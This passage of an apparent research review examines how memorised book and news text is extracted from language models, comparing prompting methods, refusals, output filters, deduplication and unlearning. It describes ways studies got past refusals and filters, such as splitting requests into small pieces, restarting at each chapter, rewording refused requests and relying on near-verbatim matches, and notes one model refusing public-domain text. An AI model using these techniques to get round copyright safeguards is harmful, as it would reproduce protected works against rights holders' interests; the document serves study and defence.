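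Some later refusals fit the explanation badly. Grok 3 reproduced *1984* until the 24th request to continue, then declined and offered to carry on in a way that respected the source. That request was no different from the 23 before it, so the refusal must have depended on something else, perhaps the text already in the conversation. GPT-4.1 also stopped partway through a series of similar requests, although it sometimes later fulfilled a request it had refused.

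The type of text may matter more than the amount. Duarte and colleagues also tested 20 well-known machine learning papers. Given the opening of a passage and asked for the rest, Claude scored 0.291 on the papers, the highest of the four large models, but only 0.008 on copyrighted books, the lowest. The passages from the papers were about half as long, which could at most double the score for the same amount of copied text. Claude probably refused far fewer requests for the papers. The full method still raised its score on them to 0.575, so the summaries and hints must have done more than avoid refusals. The study had no control on newer papers, so some of that increase may be retelling.

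Refusals make models appear to have memorised less text than they have. Rewording the refused requests doubled Claude's score on public-domain books, but the new requests asked for the same scenes, so the result does not show that smaller requests avoid refusals. Refusals were rare in the newspaper study, but the instructions had discouraged them.

### The arithmetic of short targets

Even a fully compliant model is more likely to reproduce 50 tokens exactly than 1,000. Suppose each token has a 0.99 chance of being right, provided that everything before it is right. The chances of an exact copy are then:

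0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004

Suppose a user splits the 1,000 tokens into 20 requests for 50 tokens each and starts every request from the true text before it. Each segment has a 0.605 chance of being reproduced exactly, so on average about 12 of the 20 are. The chance that all 20 are is 0.605^20, or about 0.00004, the same as for a single request for all 1,000 tokens.

The gain also depends on prompting the model with the true text. If the model continues from its own output instead, each token's probability depends on the text before it, regardless of where the requests are split. Asking in pieces then gives the same result as asking for one long reply, apart from any effect of the short requests themselves. The result depends on how well the model recovers from a mistake.

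| How each segment starts | Exact segments out of 20, on average |
| --- | --- |
| From true text | 12.1 |
| From the model's own output, with a 90% chance of getting back on track after a faulty segment | 8.5 |
| From the model's own output, with no recovery after a mistake | 1.5 |

The last figure is the sum 0.605 + 0.605² + … + 0.605^20, because a segment can be right only if all the earlier ones were.

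Ahmed and colleagues say they extracted text in instalments because long exact continuations are improbable. On this arithmetic, that reason does not apply to their loop, which never returned to the true text. The loop got past the limit on reply length and seems to have avoided some refusals, and these advantages are enough to explain why it recovered more than a single reply could.

Real models recover from some mistakes. When Llama 3.1 70B regenerated the first Harry Potter novel from its own output, it occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph and then continued correctly. An experiment by the Stanford AI Lab suggests one reason. The researchers replaced the model's internal state at one point in the novel's first sentence with the state from an unrelated prompt. If the memorised ending changed, the model had been relying on that point. In the ending "thank you very much", the word "thank"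 depended on the Dursleys' names, but "much" depended only on "thank" and "very". A model can resume producing the correct words soon after a mistake when those words depend only on the few words before them.

The example also shows that the probability cannot be 0.99 for every token, since any fluent model will predict "much" after "thank you very". Uneven probabilities raise the average number of exact segments. If all the uncertainty fell in five of the 20 segments, the other 15 would always be exact. Each of the five would be exact 13% of the time, for an average of 15.7 exact segments out of 20.

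The calculation also assumes that the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Three of the studies used settings close to greedy decoding, which always selects a token with a probability of 0.99. For those studies, 0.99 would have to be the share of positions where the model's first choice matches the book, with the misses scattered at random.

None of the five studies varied the target length while keeping everything else the same. Cooper and colleagues did so with Wikipedia passages, and OLMo 2 32B reproduced 10-token endings about ten times as often as 50-token ones. But many of the short matches were false positives, so a short match is weaker evidence of memorisation than a long one. They then set a separate threshold for each length so that only about 0.1% of unseen passages would pass. After subtracting this false-positive rate, they could count 1.06% of the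 training passages as memorised using 10-token endings and 2.64% using 50-token endings.

### Leaving the conversation

Nasr and colleagues treat the chat format and alignment as separate obstacles to extraction. In an early attempt, they asked ChatGPT to copy out a random snippet and continue from there. It copied the snippet correctly, then began an ordinary conversation by greeting the user and offering to help, which was not a refusal.

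If the chat format is the main obstacle, an indirect prompt could work by getting the model to continue a document, the task it learned first. The strongest evidence for this is that the chat model completed only 3.5% of the 1,000 passages that repetition had recovered, while OpenAI's related model without conversational training completed 75%. But Nasr and colleagues did not report how many of the chat model's failures were refusals or evasions, so either these or the chat format could explain the gap.

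Chat format does not always prevent extraction. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued novels in an ordinary chat when Ahmed and colleagues asked them to.

Getting a model to stop writing chat replies is not always enough to extract memorised text either. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write stories from summaries. It produced long matches with *The Handmaid's Tale* after training on Haruki Murakami's novels but not after training on machine-written stories, although both taught it to write prose instead of chat replies. The researchers think this is because Murakami's novels were already in the original training data, so fine-tuning on them restored access to other text in that data. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on the same novels in English also recovered text from two French novels, so the effect is not limited to one language. A broader explanation may be that a model is more likely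 to recite when its task resembles its original training, and continuing a document is only one such task.

### Telling the explanations apart

The newspaper prompt's request for the next sentence looks harmless, has a short target and gives the model real text to continue, so its success fits all three explanations equally well. A repetition prompt also looks harmless and may stop the model from responding as it would in a conversation, but it has no target passage, so target length does not explain its success.

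An open model with both a base version and a chat version would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could choose passages that the base version reproduces when given their opening words, then ask the chat version for each passage in three ways: all at once, in pieces within one conversation, and in the same pieces across separate conversations. They would need to supply the same true text each time and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

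If small requests work because they look harmless, the model should refuse the pieces less often, especially in separate conversations. If only length matters, the refusal rate should stay the same, but the model should reproduce more of the answered pieces exactly. If the chat version answers without refusing but does much worse than the base version on identical pieces, the conversational format or training is probably responsible. Each test would also need matched passages that neither version was trained on.

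### What supplied text costs

Starting every request from true text raises recovery, but the user must already have that text. If each of the 20 requests quotes the 50 tokens before its target, the user needs the 50 tokens before the passage and the first 950 tokens of the passage itself. Only the last 50 can be new. The model gets them exactly right 61% of the time, so the user gains about 30 new tokens on average. The method is more valuable to a publisher with the complete article, who learns that the model can reproduce about 12 of the 20 segments.

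For someone without the document, a fairer measure would count only the recovered words that appear in none of the prompts. Nearly all of the Harry Potter text that Ahmed and colleagues obtained from Claude would count, since they supplied only part of the opening. Almost nothing from the last round of the newspaper study would count, because the researchers quoted each true sentence in the next prompt. The text obtained by restarting GPT-4.1 at each chapter falls in between, since the restarts required only the chapters' opening sentences.

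Summaries are harder to place on this scale. They quote little, but those that Liu and colleagues used added up to about half the length of the book, and Cooper points out that writing them required the book. However, the fine-tuned models often recited a passage other than the one summarised, and such a passage was 4.4 times as likely as a random one to be among the 10% of passages most similar to the prompt. A summary can evidently elicit text that it only resembles, so someone who remembers a scene vaguely might recover part of it.

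At the extreme, a prompt can make a model output text it never saw in training. Cooper and colleagues tested an earlier method that takes a chosen sentence and searches for a shorter prompt that makes the model output it. With Llama 2 13B, the method worked on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also worked on something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model's training had ended. If researchers can keep adjusting a prompt until the model produces the target, the output is not evidence of memorisation.

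The same paper suggests calling text extractable only if it beats a matched control and a fixed procedure would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of queries. The second condition excludes a great deal of text. A passage with a probability of 10^−21 per attempt would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts for a 95% chance of success. At a thousand queries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. For decomposition prompts, researchers should also limit how much of the true text the user supplies.

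### Refusals and filters as safeguards

Strong safeguards can also help a company in court. Liu and colleagues note that a US Copyright Office report of May 2025 treated effective limits on output as a reason to count the amount copied less against the developer.

If small requests succeed because each looks harmless, a developer could assess the whole conversation before allowing the next reply. None of the five studies tested this safeguard directly. GPT-4.1's behaviour is the nearest example, though the cause of its refusals is unclear. In the main experiments, it reproduced nothing beyond a book's first chapter before refusing, and Ahmed and colleagues extracted no more than 4.0% of any book from it. Starting again at each chapter and retrying refused requests recovered more. This safeguard would also miss a user who spreads requests over several conversations, and checking all of them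 together would require much more monitoring.

Judging the conversation would do little against a repetition prompt, which needs only one message. It could also block legitimate requests, such as a student asking for a public-domain poem verse by verse. When Duarte and colleagues directly requested passages from public-domain books, Claude scored 0.051, which suggests that it was already refusing to reproduce a lot of text that anyone may copy.

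An output filter examines the reply itself, so it can work however the user obtained the text. When the filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped a reply, Liu and colleagues received an empty response that named the book and marked the start and end of the match. This happened with *Sapiens*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, among others. But the replies that got through still contained long matches, and runs of at least 50 words covered 42% of *Sapiens*. The researchers did not run Gemini without the filter, so it is unknown how much it blocked. They infer that Google keeps copies of these books to compare replies against, although a filter could also use stored fingerprints of the text.

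Small pieces are harder for filters to catch. A 20-word sentence is about 27 tokens, so a filter that checks each reply for 50-token matches would let it through. To catch it, the filter would have to join the replies before checking them. Lowering the limit to ten tokens would also block text that was not memorised, since OLMo 2 32B sometimes produced the exact next ten tokens of Wikipedia passages that were not in its training data.

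Filters that block only exact copies also let near-verbatim copies through. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues calculated that 100,000 attempts per passage would recover 12.3% of the book exactly from Llama 3.1 70B, but 18.7% if up to five tokens in 50 could differ. Llama's weights are public, so its users can run it without a filter. A filter also cannot detect text from a private document that is missing from its database.

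### Memorising less

If chat training only hides memorised text, developers should test the base model before that training. Nasr and colleagues argue that such a test would probably have easily revealed ChatGPT's memorisation.

Reducing memorisation would help whichever explanation is right, and even a partial reduction could have a large effect. In the example of 20 requests, lowering the chance of reproducing each token correctly from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts the average number of exact segments from 12.1 to 1.5, even if every request starts from true text.

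One early comparison found very little benefit from removing duplicates from the training data. Nasr and colleagues tested two pairs of Pythia models, with one model in each pair trained on the original data and the other on a deduplicated version. For the pair with 1.4 billion parameters, deduplication reduced the estimated number of extractable 50-token sequences by 5%, from 4.37 million to 4.15 million. For the pair with 6.9 billion, the estimate stayed at 6.76 million. Memorised text made up a slightly larger share of the output after deduplication, rising from 0.45% to 0.58% in the smaller pair. The researchers attribute these results to a deduplication method that was too coarse to catch enough of the repetition.

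More thorough deduplication might reduce extraction much further. In the 2026 experiment with Comma, the model reproduced a far larger share of the passages that occurred at least ten times in its training data than of those that occurred once. But the experiment compared different passages in one model, and popular passages may differ from obscure ones in ways other than repetition. A direct test would be to train a second model on data without the repeated passages.

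It is also unclear whether a model would perform better or worse if it memorised less. Nasr and colleagues estimate that memorised text takes up about a tenth of the capacity of GPT-Neo, an open model with six billion parameters, but they leave this question open.

Developers can also try to remove memorised text after training, which researchers call unlearning. The Stanford AI Lab tested three methods on 90 memorised sequences of at least 50 tokens each. One treated model produced a stock saying about books and travel when given the first three lines of a Shakespeare sonnet, but continued the poem correctly when given several more lines. Across all three methods, longer or slightly altered prompts drew out 10 to 15 more memorised tokens. That is too few to count as extraction by the usual standard, but it shows that the methods had left some of the text in the weights.

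The special layer that researchers added to Llama 3.1 8B in 2026 also had uneven results. It greatly reduced extraction of one Harry Potter novel, but for another it barely outperformed an ordinary extra layer.
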